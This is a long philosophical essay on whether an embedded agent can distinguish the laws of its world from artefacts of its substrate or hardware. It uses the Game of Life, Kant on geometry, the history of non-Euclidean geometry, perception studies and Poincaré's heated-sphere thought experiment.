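# Can an embedded agent tell the laws of its world from artefacts of what it runs on?

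## What is a fact about the world, and what is a fact about what it runs on?

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it observes and acts on. Its sensors, memory and reasoning machinery are made of the same stuff as everything around it and obey the same laws. Underneath the world, a computer or some medium may carry out those laws step by step. Whatever carries out a world's laws is its *substrate*.

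An embedded agent finds regularities, and some of them are laws of its world. Others come from the substrate, which is what the world runs on, or from the agent's own hardware, the parts of the world that do its sensing, remembering and reasoning. Can the agent tell from the inside which are which? Relevant work is spread across computer science, physics and the philosophy of geometry, which do not share a vocabulary, so the terms need to be defined first.

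*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains what is peculiar about embedded agents through two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He observes the game only on a screen and acts on it only through a controller, so for him it is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be, and he never has to think about himself, because his brain is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change and has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as the things she reasons about.

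Demski and Garrabrant call agents of Alexei's kind "dualistic". The wiki entry *Embedded Agency* also uses "Cartesian", after Descartes, who held that mind and body are two substances. Theorists model a Cartesian agent as standing outside its world, connected to it only by input and output channels. Much of the theory of rational choice assumes such an agent. One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner.

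If the picture stutters, Alexei can look at the console, or borrow another television and see whether the stutter goes away. Emmy cannot make checks like these. Demski and Garrabrant remark that embedded agents cannot step outside the universe to think about how to think. Nor can they step outside it to inspect what it runs on.

### A world with one law

It helps to have a world small enough to know completely. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, in which one local rule updates every cell step by step. The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970. Its grid is a plane of squares. Each cell is either on or off and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. To find a cell's next state, count how many of its neighbours are on now:

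- with exactly three, the cell is on at the next step, whatever it was before;
- with exactly two, it stays as it is;
- with any other number, it is off.

Three live cells in a row on an otherwise empty plane become a column after one step. The middle cell has two live neighbours and stays on, each end cell has only one and goes off, and the empty cells directly above and below the middle one have three each and come on. After another step, the column becomes a row again. Five cells in the right arrangement make a glider, a shape that reappears after four steps one cell further along a diagonal.

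The philosopher Dennett writes in *Real Patterns* that this one rule is the entire physics of the Life world, and that the world has "no backstage", meaning that there are no hidden variables and everything that affects the next step is visible on the grid. This is true of the Life world, but the laptop running it has a large backstage, including memory addresses, a processor clock and a fan, none of which appears in the rule. Dennett also mentions versions of the program that colour each live cell by its age. A cell's age doesn't affect what it does next, so the colours belong to the program and not to the world.

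Other substrates would also work. *The Existence of Software* pictures the Life grid as an array of light bulbs, across which a glider moves while every bulb stays put. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* introduces a simpler, one-dimensional automaton as a row of school students. Each student wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of the two classmates beside her is wearing one now. A *realisation* of a set of laws is a particular way in which a substrate carries them out. The students provide one realisation of the hat rule, and a chip could provide another.

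If reasoning is a kind of computation, a Life world could in principle contain something that asks questions about that world. Suitable arrangements of cells can store data, carry signals and act as logic gates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Paul Rendell has built a working Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer) inside Life. Dennett cites William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing a universal computer would take about 10¹³ cells, which would need a screen three kilometres across at one millimetre per cell. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) similarly defines an embedded agent as a computation that a computationally universal environment simulates through its own changes of state.

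### Three facts about a chess program

Three things are true while an ordinary chess program runs: bishops move diagonally, a move takes 40 milliseconds, and there is no largest prime number.

A *structural fact* is one that stays the same in every realisation of the laws, as it does in chess that bishops move diagonally. The Open University's *Formal systems* uses chess to illustrate this independence from the medium. The game is the same whether the pieces are wood, ivory, living people, patterns of voltage in a computer or, with some imagination, ships at sea.

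The 40 milliseconds are an *artefact*, a regularity that would change if the same laws were realised differently or if someone observed them with different hardware. A faster processor would lower the figure, and if the pieces were ships, a move might take a day.

The fact about primes, by contrast, is a *necessary fact*, meaning that it holds whatever the laws are, as most people think theorems of arithmetic do. In Euclid's proof, you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add one, and the result must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. The proof doesn't depend on bishops or on there being a board.

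Let *L* be a set of laws and *R* a set of possible realisations of *L*, each paired with the hardware of some observer. A regularity is structural if it holds in every member of *R*. It is an artefact if it holds in the actual member but fails in some other. It is necessary if it holds under every choice of *L*. Every necessary regularity is therefore also structural, but the only structural regularities worth testing by experiment are those that would fail under other laws.

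Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, gives a usable criterion for when two games or other rule-governed systems count as realisations of the same laws, which he calls formal equivalence. Each position in one system must have a unique counterpart in the other, the starting positions must correspond, and whenever a move leads from one position to another in the first system, a move must lead between their counterparts in the second. He adds that this is slightly stricter than necessary. His example is peg solitaire, in which one peg jumps over a neighbour into an empty hole and the player removes the peg that was jumped. Replacing the pegs with marbles or helicopters would not affect the game. The game is also equivalent to one in which the player transfers thirty-three dominoes between two baskets, three at a time, according to the letters and numerals on them, even though the dominoes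 lie in a heap unlike the solitaire board and none of them jumps over another.

So even the layout of the board in space is an artefact of playing with pegs. The translation preserves only which positions lead to which. Similarly, a computer's memory has no geometrical diagonals, so the structural fact about a bishop is that its move changes its row and column by the same number of squares. An agent that wants the structural facts about its world may have to discard much of how those facts appear to it.

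### An artefact of what, compared with what?

The definition of an artefact refers to other realisations, so whether a fact is an artefact depends on which ones we include. If we compare the chess program only with copies on the same model of laptop, the 40 milliseconds hold in every case, so they are structural within that set. They become an artefact if we include every machine that can run the program.

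The program's favourite opening move is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what we count as the laws, even when the machine stays the same. Haugeland distinguishes formal equivalence, in which two systems allow corresponding moves, from what he calls formal imitation, in which an automatic system must also choose the corresponding move. If the laws are the rules of chess, the favourite opening is an artefact of one program, since another program can follow the same rules and open differently. If the laws are this program's whole procedure for choosing moves, the preference is structural, since every faithful imitation opens the same way.

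Levels can also stack. Dennett imagines a chess-playing computer built out of gliders on the Life plane, which may in turn be running on a laptop. The glider's four-step cycle is an artefact relative to chess, since a chess computer made of transistors has no gliders, but it is a structural fact relative to Life, since it holds whether Life runs on a laptop or on light bulbs. Whether a regularity counts as an artefact therefore depends on which laws and which alternative realisations we have in mind. This is a practical difficulty for Emmy, who has to guess at the laws and has only ever encountered one realisation of them.

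### Substrate and hardware

An agent's own instruments can introduce artefacts into its records. Suppose an observer built inside a Game of Life world detects passing gliders with a device that needs thirty steps to reset. Its records will never show two gliders less than thirty steps apart. This minimum gap comes from the detector, and a second detector that resets faster could record gliders closer together.

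Now suppose that the laptop has memory for only a million columns of cells, and that the programmer has joined the last column to the first. A glider that leaves on the right comes back on the left. The local law is unchanged, since every cell still has eight neighbours and obeys Conway's rule, but the world now has a circumference, which an unbounded plane would lack. The observer can't remove the circumference by building a new detector. It would have to move its whole world to a bigger machine, which it can't reach because the machine is outside that world.

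An agent can examine, vary and replace at least part of its hardware, because that hardware is inside the world, but it cannot reach the substrate the world runs on. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technological civilisations, considers what traces a computational substrate might leave if our universe were a simulation. It suggests looking for limits that a finite computational grid would impose, rounding errors in the execution of physical laws, and resource-saving shortcuts that observers would see as quantum phenomena. The review does not claim that any of these traces has been found.

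Hardware artefacts are much more familiar. Dennett points out that people spot a pattern at once when it is symmetrical about a vertical axis, but often miss it when it is rotated a few degrees. This is a fact about human eyes and brains, because the pattern is symmetrical at any angle. By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point listing, whether or not anyone can find that description. Creatures with other sense organs might easily see patterns that humans overlook.

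### Three ways to go wrong

An agent can mistake an artefact for a law. The observer with the slow detector might conclude that gliders repel one another at short range and build a theory of that force. The theory will predict well until somebody changes the detector.

An agent can also mistake a law of its world for a necessary truth. In Life no influence travels faster than one cell per step, because a cell's next state depends only on itself and the cells that touch it. An automaton whose rule includes cells two squares away can have a limit twice as high, but an observer in Life might conclude that nothing could exceed one cell per step in any conceivable world. This mistake is harder to correct than the one about gliders, because an agent does not usually test what it believes could not be otherwise. The standard human example is Euclidean geometry, which Kant and many others held to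 be necessary.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a law as an artefact. Another observer in Life, who thinks its world runs on a computer, could attribute the speed limit to a slow processor. That would be wrong, because the limit is the same on any processor and on a field of light bulbs. *The Search for Technosignatures* risks the same mistake in its suggestion about quantum phenomena. Quantum mechanics is among the best-tested laws in physics, and anyone who calls part of it a shortcut would need to say which laws the shortcut makes easier to run, and what we would observe if they were run without it.

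The first two mistakes can combine. If every record an agent has and every alternative it can imagine have passed through the same hardware, the agent may mistake a quirk of that hardware for something every world must have. *Kant Meets Cyberpunk* raises a possibility of this kind when it suggests that minds built differently, but no less intelligent, might not experience reality as objects in space at all.

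### Four levels of "computation"

*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a draft on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to place necessary, structural and artefactual facts on a scale rather than in three separate categories. Its author describes the post as incoherent and under major revision, so it is best read as a sketch. The draft argues against agent foundations, the attempt to characterise agency in the abstract, using a method from Kant's attack on proofs of God's existence. The method is to list every level of abstraction at which someone could define the concept, then show that no level has enough content for the proof. The draft's comparison case is "computation", which has a meaning at each of four levels.

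1. What a Turing machine can or cannot produce. There is enough content at this level to prove that Turing machines and the lambda calculus, a quite different formalism, compute the same things.
2. What belongs to which complexity class. This divides up the computable problems according to how the resources they need grow with the size of the input, and it leaves everything at the first level true.
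3. What is computable in our universe. The draft places the Cobham–Edmonds thesis here, according to which only problems with polynomial running times are tractable. It is a claim about our universe, but so general that universes very unlike ours might satisfy it too.
4. What a real computer computes, where chips or neurons bring in the physical laws that govern them.

The draft proposes placing a theory among the levels by asking how different a universe could be with a given strategy for aligning AI still working there. For instance, would the strategy work with different physics but the same mathematics? One can ask the same question of any claim. The equivalence of Turing machines and the lambda calculus holds in every universe. The Cobham–Edmonds thesis, if true, holds in this universe and in an unknown range of others. The chess program's figure of 40 milliseconds holds only for machines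 of a certain speed, even within this universe.

Even the top of the scale may depend partly on facts about our universe. The draft quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who asks whether the Church–Turing thesis, which identifies the computable with what Turing machines can compute, is an empirical claim about physical reality, a definition of a word, or a little of both. If it is partly empirical, then people learned part of the seemingly universal meaning of "computation" from this universe.

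Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Alex Altair, in *Agent foundations*, argues that agency, like computation, is independent of its substrate, and that he can therefore study it by proving theorems and doesn't need experiments. A commenter on his post replies that only experiment shows where such a theory applies, and gives the example of an algorithm that provably runs in polynomial time (a fact at the second level) but has constants so large that nobody can use it (a fact at the fourth).

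## Why did people take Euclidean geometry for necessary?

Euclid wrote his *Elements* around 300 BC and derived its geometry from a short list of assumptions. For about two thousand years, most educated people believed his theorems were truths about physical space that no observation could overturn. In fact, space is very slightly curved, and the theorems hold in it only approximately. These people were reasoning about a world from inside it, and they mistook one of its contingent features for a necessary one. The record of how they came to believe this, and how they discovered their mistake, is unusually full.

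### Kant's argument

The best-known defence of the old view is Immanuel Kant's. He sorts judgements in two ways. A judgement is *a priori* if its justification doesn't depend on experience, and empirical if it does. It is *analytic* if it is true by definition, as "all bachelors are unmarried" is, and *synthetic* if it adds something the definitions don't contain. In the introduction to his main work, which a philosophy textbook reprints as *Transcendental Idealism*, Kant has no doubt that all our knowledge begins with experience. He is asking what justifies geometry, so his view doesn't require anyone to be born knowing it.

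The argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) runs roughly as follows.

1. Geometrical propositions are certain and have no exceptions. We are aware that space must have three dimensions, and not merely that it does.
2. Experience cannot give us that. It would only entitle us to say that nobody has yet come across a space with more than three.
3. So geometrical knowledge is a priori.
4. It is not true by definition either. From the bare concepts "line" and "triangle" you cannot derive that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third.
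5. What concepts cannot supply must come from *intuition*, Kant's word for immediate awareness of an object. Since geometry is a priori, we must have this intuition before we perceive any object.
6. We can have an intuition in advance of all objects only if it concerns ourselves, namely the form in which our senses receive whatever affects them.

Kant concludes that space is the form in which we perceive things outside us, and that geometry describes this form. In his view, things considered apart from how they affect us are not in space.

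Kant therefore uses "necessary" in a narrower sense than the one defined earlier, in which necessary facts hold whatever the laws are. He says we cannot judge whether other thinking beings are bound by the conditions that limit our own intuition. In his view, "All things are side by side in space" is true only of things as we sense them, but it is true of all of those, so no human being will ever meet an object that breaks the rules of geometry.

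Kant's position is odd in terms of artefacts and laws, because he placed geometry on the observer's side, as something a differently built observer might lack. That sounds like an artefact of our hardware, though the comparison is loose, since Kant's knowing subject contributes space and so is not itself a brain in space. Kant distinguished space from ordinary sensory artefacts. He says colours and the taste of wine also depend on the sense organs, but they can differ between people and give us no a priori knowledge, whereas space is a condition of our perceiving outer objects at all. An observer in the Game of Life can change its glider detector and see what happens to its records. We can't do the same with space, because we have no second form of intuition to switch to.

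### The axiom of parallels

One of Euclid's assumptions had always looked less obvious than the others. In its modern form, it says that through a point off a straight line there is exactly one line that never meets the first, however far you extend both. This axiom in particular had prompted a great many apparent proofs, as the physicist and physiologist Helmholtz notes in *The Origin and Meaning of Geometrical Axioms* (1876), but none of them worked.

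In the 1820s two people gave up on proving the parallel postulate and asked what would follow if it were false. Nikolai Lobachevsky lectured on the resulting geometry at Kazan in 1826 and, according to the physics paper *Einstein's Dream* (2012), first published on it in 1829. János Bolyai, a Hungarian army officer, published much the same geometry in 1832. In this geometry, many lines through a given point never meet a given line, and the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°, by an amount that grows with its area. Carl Friedrich Gauss had been convinced since about 1816 that such a geometry was possible, but published nothing on it.

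Bernhard Riemann generalised the whole subject in a lecture at Göttingen in 1854. The historian Merz (1906) reports that Gauss had asked for the lecture, came to hear it and was deeply impressed, and that it appeared in print only after Riemann's death. Riemann started from the distance between two neighbouring points. In Euclid's space Pythagoras' theorem gives it as

ds² = dx² + dy² + dz².

Riemann allowed any expression of the form ds² = Σ gᵢⱼ dxᵢ dxⱼ, in which the coefficients gᵢⱼ may change from place to place. The coefficients determine a number at each point, called the curvature. If solid bodies can move freely without changing shape, the curvature must be the same everywhere, which leaves three cases.

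| Curvature | Lines through a point that never meet a given line | Angles of a triangle |
|---|---|---|
| zero (Euclid) | one | exactly 180° |
| positive (like a sphere) | none | more than 180° |
| negative (Lobachevsky, Bolyai) | infinitely many | less than 180° |

Helmholtz valued calculation with coefficients because it keeps everyday experience out of proofs. Someone who proves theorems by drawing figures can rely on such experience without noticing, for instance when deciding that a certain line can be drawn.

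The negatively curved geometry could still have contained a contradiction. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami used a model to show that it was as consistent as Euclid's. The model's space is the inside of an ordinary ball, and its "straight lines" are the ball's chords. Its rule for measuring length makes objects shrink as they approach the surface, so the surface is infinitely far away. Chords that would meet only outside the ball never meet in the model, so through a point off a given chord you can draw any number of chords that miss it, as Lobachevsky's geometry requires. Since the model consists entirely of Euclidean objects, any contradiction in the new geometry would also be a contradiction in Euclid's.

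None of this refutes Kant. If geometry is synthetic, as he says at step 4, then denying one of its axioms contradicts no definition, so one should expect a consistent alternative. He could have granted that mathematicians can calculate with other spaces and still insisted that nobody can experience one.

### Beings on a surface

Helmholtz disputed that last claim. He asks the reader to imagine reasoning beings with only two dimensions, who live on a surface and perceive nothing outside it. If the surface is an infinite plane, they will arrive at our school geometry. If it is a sphere, the shortest path between two points is an arc of a great circle, and they will say that any two straight lines meet twice if extended far enough. They will have no concept of parallels, and the angles of their triangles will add up to more than 180°. They will also have no concept of figures with the same shape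 but different sizes, because a bigger triangle has bigger angles. On an egg, a triangle cannot move from the blunt end to the sharp end without changing its form. All these beings have the same powers of logic, but they arrive at different axioms because they live on different surfaces.

We can easily imagine the world of beings who live on a surface, because it is ours with one dimension removed. Curved three-dimensional space is harder to imagine, so Helmholtz worked out what it would look like. To a newcomer from flat space, distant objects in a negatively curved world would seem closer than they were and would seem to grow as he approached. Certain lenses have the same effect, and people with new spectacles learn to judge distances correctly within hours. In a positively curved world, light could travel all the way round, and an observer would see the back of his own head behind everything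 else. For Helmholtz, imagining a world means imagining the whole series of sense impressions one would have in it. By that standard we can imagine a curved world, so Euclid's axioms cannot be a fixed form that our senses impose.

He made an exception for a fourth dimension. It would be something entirely new rather than a modification of what we have, and he thought our bodily organisation leaves us unable to imagine it. So he rejected Kant's view of parallels but kept something like it for the number of dimensions, which is one of Kant's own examples.

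A Kantian can reply that Helmholtz's traveller only describes a curved world in Euclidean pictures, as distortions of a familiar scene. This is partly fair, but the traveller eventually stops noticing the distortions, and it is then hard to say what remains of the Euclidean form. The reply also leaves open what the traveller's instruments would measure.

### Why nobody could have noticed

If space is curved, surveyors and carpenters missed it for two thousand years because the triangles they measured were too small. In a space or on a surface of constant curvature κ, the angles of a triangle exceed 180° by κ times its area, in radians. If κ is negative, they fall short of 180° instead. On a small enough triangle, the difference is smaller than the instrument's error.

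The effect of curvature very nearly disappears over small areas even on the surface of the Earth, which everyone agrees is round. Scholz, in *C.F. Gauß' Präzisionsmessungen terrestrischer Dreiecke und seine Überlegungen zur empirischen Fundierung*, gives an example from the Dutch survey that preceded Gauss's own. One of its larger triangles covered about 300 km², so its angles should have added up to about 1.5 arcseconds (1/3600 of a degree each) more than 180°, but the typical error in measuring a single direction was 2.7 arcseconds. Beings confined to a stretch of surface that size, with those instruments, would have had no reason to doubt that they lived on a plane.

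Gauss did far better while surveying the kingdom of Hanover, when he measured a triangle between three mountains, the Brocken, the Hohehagen and the Inselsberg, with sides of about 69, 85 and 107 km and an area of 2920 km². The roundness of the Earth should add 14.85 arcseconds to the sum of its angles, and he found 14.21, about 0.6 less. Scholz calculates from this that if space itself is curved, its radius of curvature must be more than about five times the radius of the Earth. Surveyors did not noticeably improve on Gauss's precision until lasers arrived in the 1960s.

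We can calculate the size of the real effect from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, in which a mass curves the space around it. Near the surface of a body of mass *M* and radius *R*, the curvature is of the order of *GM*/*c*²*R*³, where *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* the speed of light. For the Earth, *GM*/*c*² is 4.4 millimetres. Dividing by the cube of the Earth's radius, 6370 km, gives about 1.7 × 10⁻²³ per square metre, and multiplying by the area of Gauss's triangle gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ radians, or about 1 × 10⁻⁸ arcseconds. Scholz cites a fuller calculation that gives 3 × 10⁻¹³ radians, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸ arcseconds. The two agree well enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

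If we take the larger figure, Gauss's discrepancy was ten million times the effect. Over 100 km, the effect shifts a line of sight by 30 nanometres, less than a tenth of the wavelength of visible light. His discrepancy also had the wrong sign, since the Earth's mass makes the angles add up to slightly more than 180 degrees and he found slightly less. The excess for a triangle chalked on the floor of a room is several hundred million times smaller still. No human sense and no instrument before the twentieth century could have detected the effect on Earth.

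Lobachevsky proposed testing Euclidean geometry on a triangle formed by the star Sirius and two positions of the Earth six months apart. According to *Einstein's Dream*, he was apparently the first to propose such a test in public. The plan was sound, but he had unreliable data. According to Scholz, he relied on a reported shift of 1.24 arcseconds in the position of Sirius, one of several such reports that astronomers disputed. Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel made the first reliable measurement of this kind, for another star, in 1838.

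### Did Gauss mean it as a test?

According to a popular story, Gauss climbed mountains to find out whether space is Euclidean. The main source is an 1856 memoir by his friend Sartorius von Waltershausen. Sartorius reports Gauss's view that the axiom of parallels cannot be proved, but that we know from experience, for example from the angles of the triangle formed by the mountains, that it is approximately correct.

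Scholz describes how historians came to doubt this. In 1972 Arthur Miller called the experiment a myth. He thought the story came from a misreading of Gauss's treatise on curved surfaces, which uses the same triangle to check whether the Earth's departure from a perfect sphere affects the survey. Ernst Breitenberger made a better case in 1984, arguing that Gauss's calculations assumed Euclidean space throughout and that nobody before Riemann had a concept of curved three-dimensional space to test. Breitenberger accepted that Gauss had mentioned the axiom in conversation, sometimes with the triangle as an example, and thought that admirers had embellished the rest.

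Scholz disagrees with both. He points out that Miller does not mention Sartorius in his article. Against Breitenberger, he shows that a small anomaly in the triangle of light rays would appear almost unchanged in the angles that Gauss measured. The two sets of angles differ because the rays run straight from peak to peak, while a surveyor's theodolite measures horizontal angles at each peak. Gauss had also kept the big triangle out of the network of smaller ones from which he took the dimensions of the Earth, so the check was not circular. And he knew the relation between angle sum and area without Riemann's theory.

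Scholz calls his own case good circumstantial evidence, which seems right, since no document in Gauss's hand establishes what he did with the triangle. For the history of the idea, Gauss's letters matter more than why he made the survey. In 1824 he wrote that if non-Euclidean geometry were the true one, and its constant were comparable with distances we can measure on Earth or in the sky, we could determine that constant from observation. In 1831 he wrote that experience shows the constant to be enormous compared with anything measurable. He had stopped treating geometry as certain in advance of measurement, nearly a century before any measurement contradicted Euclidean geometry.

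### The eclipse, and what was left to defend

General relativity predicts that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. Newton's theory gives 0.87 if we treat light as particles that fall towards the Sun in flat space. The curvature of space accounts for the difference. British expeditions photographed the stars around the Sun during the total eclipse of May 1919, when the sky was dark enough to see them, and reported shifts that favoured the larger value. Radio astronomers have since confirmed that value far more precisely.

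P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, offered a limited defence of Kant in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966). If Kant's geometry describes space as we see and picture it, perhaps physics does not refute him. Nobody can picture two different straight lines through the same two points, and physical evidence such as a photograph of an eclipse will not change that.

This defence is partly right, but it saves much less than Kant claimed. He held that geometry is valid for everything that outer experience could ever present to us, and that includes the photographs of 1919. Mental pictures are also less accurate than the defence requires. No one can picture a triangle exactly enough to tell whether its angles add up to 180° or 180.01°. A strip of slightly curved space would look the same in the imagination as a flat one, and we cannot picture two lines that meet again only after a billion kilometres.

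Helmholtz had anticipated that a strict Kantian could also reply that a body counts as rigid only if it behaves as Euclid's axioms require. Every contrary measurement would then prove that the measuring rod was bent. Helmholtz agreed that no experience could refute this, but he pointed out that the axioms would then merely define the word "rigid", and Kant's fourth step is that they are more than definitions. Whether one may still blame the rods, for instance by supposing a force that distorts everything alike, is a question about measurement that goes beyond Kant.

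### The geometry people carry around

If the mind does bring a geometry of its own, psychologists should be able to find it. This is difficult because nearly everyone they can test has learned Euclidean geometry at school.

For *Flexible intuitions of Euclidean geometry in an Amazonian indigene group* (2011), Izard, Pica and colleagues therefore went to the Mundurucu, who live in the Brazilian Amazon and whose language has no words for parallel lines or right angles. They described two worlds to 22 adults and 8 children from isolated villages. One world was flat and endless, illustrated with a table, and the other was very round, illustrated with half a calabash. Both contained villages (points) and paths that ran straight ahead (lines). The participants answered 21 questions about each world, such as whether a path could pass through a village without ever crossing another path.

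The adults answered 93% of the questions about the flat world correctly, and the children 96%. For the round world, the figures were 72% and 74%. All straight lines cross on a sphere, but 92% of the relevant Mundurucu answers said that some never do. American adults (98%) and French children (94%) made this mistake slightly more often. The Mundurucu more easily accepted that two lines can cross twice on a sphere, and gave the flat-world answer to those questions only 42% of the time.

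In a second task, the participants saw the two lower corners of a triangle and indicated the angle at the missing third corner, with their hands or with a simple measuring device. On the plane, the three angles added up to between 180° and 184° on average in each group tested. On the sphere, where the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180°, the averages were between 189° and 202°.

So people with no schooling in geometry have roughly Euclidean intuitions about flat surfaces and can partly adjust them for curved ones, but still expect parallel lines on surfaces that have none. Science News' *Geometric minds skip school* reports that Izard's group sympathises with Kant's view that such intuitions are innate. The study's own conclusion is more cautious, and its results for young children justify that caution. American children aged five and six had a weaker bias towards flat-world answers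 and did not adapt their answers to the sphere at all. Their estimates of the missing angle depended only on how far apart the two given corners were. This fits an intuition that grows during childhood, and all children grow up in a world too close to flat for them to notice any difference.

What people say about ideal lines may also differ from how they navigate. In *Wormholes in virtual space*, Warren, Rothman and colleagues had people explore a virtual hedge maze that could not exist in flat space. Participants wore headsets and walked freely in a room 12 metres square. The maze contained eight objects, and in one version two corridors contained an invisible "wormhole". Anyone who walked through it moved, without a visible jump, to another part of the maze that was 6 or 10 metres away and rotated by 90°. Twenty people learned this version, and 19 learned an ordinary one with the same layout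 of paths.

The wormhole maze was about as easy to learn as the ordinary one, taking 1.8 training trials per object against 1.6. Half of each group then took a test of shortcuts. They walked to one object, the hedges vanished, and they had to head straight for another. In the ordinary maze they were off by 4° on average. In the wormhole maze, when heading for objects near a wormhole, they were off by 37° towards where the object would lie if reached through the wormhole. Heading exactly there would have put them off by 45°. Participants found A easily from the starting point but headed somewhere else when looking for it from B, so a single flat map would have to put A in two places to match what they did, which is impossible.

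In a second experiment with 11 people, some objects even changed order. Seen from the same starting point, a target and its neighbour switched sides in 66% of cases. Only one of the 11 mentioned anything odd, and nobody did in the first experiment. When asked to draw the maze, those who had learned the impossible version drew neat, flat sketches without crossing paths, although any correct drawing must have them.

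Warren and colleagues conclude that people navigate by a "labelled graph", a network of places joined by paths, with a rough length for each path and a rough angle for each junction, but no overall coordinate system. *Probing the Invariant Structure of Spatial Knowledge* (Ericson and Warren, 2020) gives further support from three new mazes. *Pointing errors in non-metric virtual environments* (Glennerster, 2020) reports a pointing experiment from another laboratory, in which the best-fitting model let separate regions rotate independently and did better than a model with a single distorted space. The question is still open, because Warren's statistical comparison tests the graph against an accurate Euclidean map, and a flat map distorted to fit the paths people walked would produce some of the same errors. But the results are a difficulty for the view that the mind forces all experience into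 Euclidean form, since the participants spent up to an hour or so in a space that broke Euclidean rules and used it competently.

Each corridor of the wormhole maze is perfectly flat, unlike the space of general relativity. The maze departs from Euclidean geometry only in how its corridors join up, so a person who checks short stretches one at a time will find nothing wrong.

### Was it the mind or the world?

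The near-flatness of space explains why nobody met a counterexample to Euclid's geometry, and partly explains why it seemed obvious. Helmholtz thought the decisive experience was that large and small bodies can have the same shape, which is possible only in flat space. People saw this every day and came to reject any picture that conflicted with it, without working out the connection. Poincaré concluded in *Science and Hypothesis* that beings with minds and senses like ours, but brought up in a suitably different world, would have arrived at a different geometry.

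Flatness cannot be the whole explanation, because a belief can have no known exceptions without anyone thinking it necessary. Every swan that Europeans had seen before they reached Australia was white, yet philosophers did not conclude that swans must be white. Something about us made people treat geometry differently. The Mundurucu results are evidence of a real tendency to give flat-world answers, which persisted even with a calabash on the table. Part of this tendency may be inborn, but evolution would have shaped it in animals that lived in nearly flat space, so its content would still come from the world. The explanations from mind and world are therefore compatible. On the present evidence, the flatness of local space is the main explanation, and our habit of testing what is possible by trying to picture it led us to mistake a very good approximation for a necessity.

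The human case is encouraging for an embedded agent because people corrected the error without stepping outside space or acquiring new senses. They needed a description of the alternatives that did not rely on pictures, which they had by 1854, and they needed to look somewhere else. Starlight that grazes the Sun crosses a far longer stretch of curved space than a line of sight in Hanover does, so the bending adds up to enough for a telescope to measure. Curvature also varies from place to place, and someone with good enough instruments will sooner or later detect a regularity that varies. But a feature of the substrate might affect every part of a world equally. There would then be no equivalent of the Sun to observe, and we can't learn from the human case what an agent should do.

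The mistake about Euclidean geometry is also a selected case. We know about it because we corrected it, and the history leaves out any errors that we all still share. The belief that space has three dimensions might be one of them. Kant was certain that space has exactly three, and Helmholtz, who disagreed with him about nearly everything else in geometry, thought that our bodies prevent us from imagining a fourth. Poincaré suspected that someone who devoted a lifetime to it might be able to imagine one.

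## Can measurement settle the geometry of a world?

To measure space, you have to trust a ruler. Helmholtz thought that defenders of Euclidean geometry gained little by blaming the ruler whenever a measurement conflicted with it. The mathematician Henri Poincaré took this defence more seriously. In *Science and Hypothesis*, he describes a world whose inhabitants make no mistakes in measuring it, yet arrive at a different geometry from the one an outsider would give it.

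### The heated sphere

Seen from outside, the world is the inside of a large ball of radius *R* in ordinary Euclidean space. Poincaré gives it these laws:

- The temperature is highest at the centre and falls to absolute zero at the surface. At a distance *r* from the centre it is proportional to *R*² − *r*².
- All bodies respond to heat alike, and their length is proportional to their absolute temperature.
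- A body that moves takes on the temperature of its new surroundings at once.
- The refractive index is inversely proportional to *R*² − *r*², so light travels more slowly further out, and most rays bend into arcs of circles.

A ruler of length ℓ at the centre therefore has the length ℓ(1 − *r*²/*R*²) at distance *r*. To find how many times it fits along a radius, add up the short steps, each divided by the length of the ruler at that point:

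*N*(*r*) = (1/ℓ) ∫₀ʳ d*s* / (1 − *s*²/*R*²) = (*R*/ℓ) artanh(*r*/*R*).

The inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, grows without limit as *r*/*R* approaches 1. The last column gives the ratio of circumference to diameter that the inhabitants measure for the circle at each distance. In Euclidean geometry, this ratio is 3.14 for every circle.

| Distance from the centre, seen from outside | Length of a metre rule there | Distance from the centre, measured inside | Circumference ÷ diameter, measured inside |
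|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*R* | 75 cm | 0.55*R* | 3.81 |
| 0.9*R* | 19 cm | 1.47*R* | 10.1 |
| 0.99*R* | 2 cm | 2.65*R* | 59 |

The inhabitants never reach the surface, because their legs shrink with everything else as they approach it and each step is shorter than the last. They conclude that their world is infinite. They measure a curvature of −4/*R*² at every point, which makes their space the hyperbolic space of Lobachevsky and Bolyai, and they cannot tell the centre of the ball from any other point by measuring.

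They can't detect the distortion by looking, either. Light slows down by the same factor as rulers shrink, so it takes the same time to cross a ruler anywhere. Light takes the quickest route between two points, which is therefore also the route along which the fewest rulers fit. Seen from outside, a light ray and a taut string both bow towards the centre, where the rulers are longest, but from inside the string looks straight.

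If Gauss had lived in such a ball, and *R* had been more than about ten times the radius of the Earth, his mountain triangle would have shown nothing unusual. This follows from applying Scholz's limit on the curvature of space to the ball.

Solid bodies in our world also change size with temperature. Poincaré says we leave this out of geometry because the changes are small and irregular, so we regard them as accidents. In the heated sphere, the changes are regular and common to all bodies, and the inhabitants include them in their account of space.

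### Geometry plus physics

Poincaré's world supports *geometric conventionalism*, the view that the geometry of space is at least partly a matter of choice. The argument has five steps.

1. Nobody observes the shape of space directly. We observe rods, clocks and rays of light.
2. To get from these to a geometry we need assumptions about how they behave, for instance that a rod keeps its length when we carry it about.
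3. Observation therefore tests a geometry only together with some physics.
4. If the combination fails, we can keep the geometry and change the physics, by adding an influence that distorts the instruments.
5. We can do this for any geometry, so no observation forces one on us.

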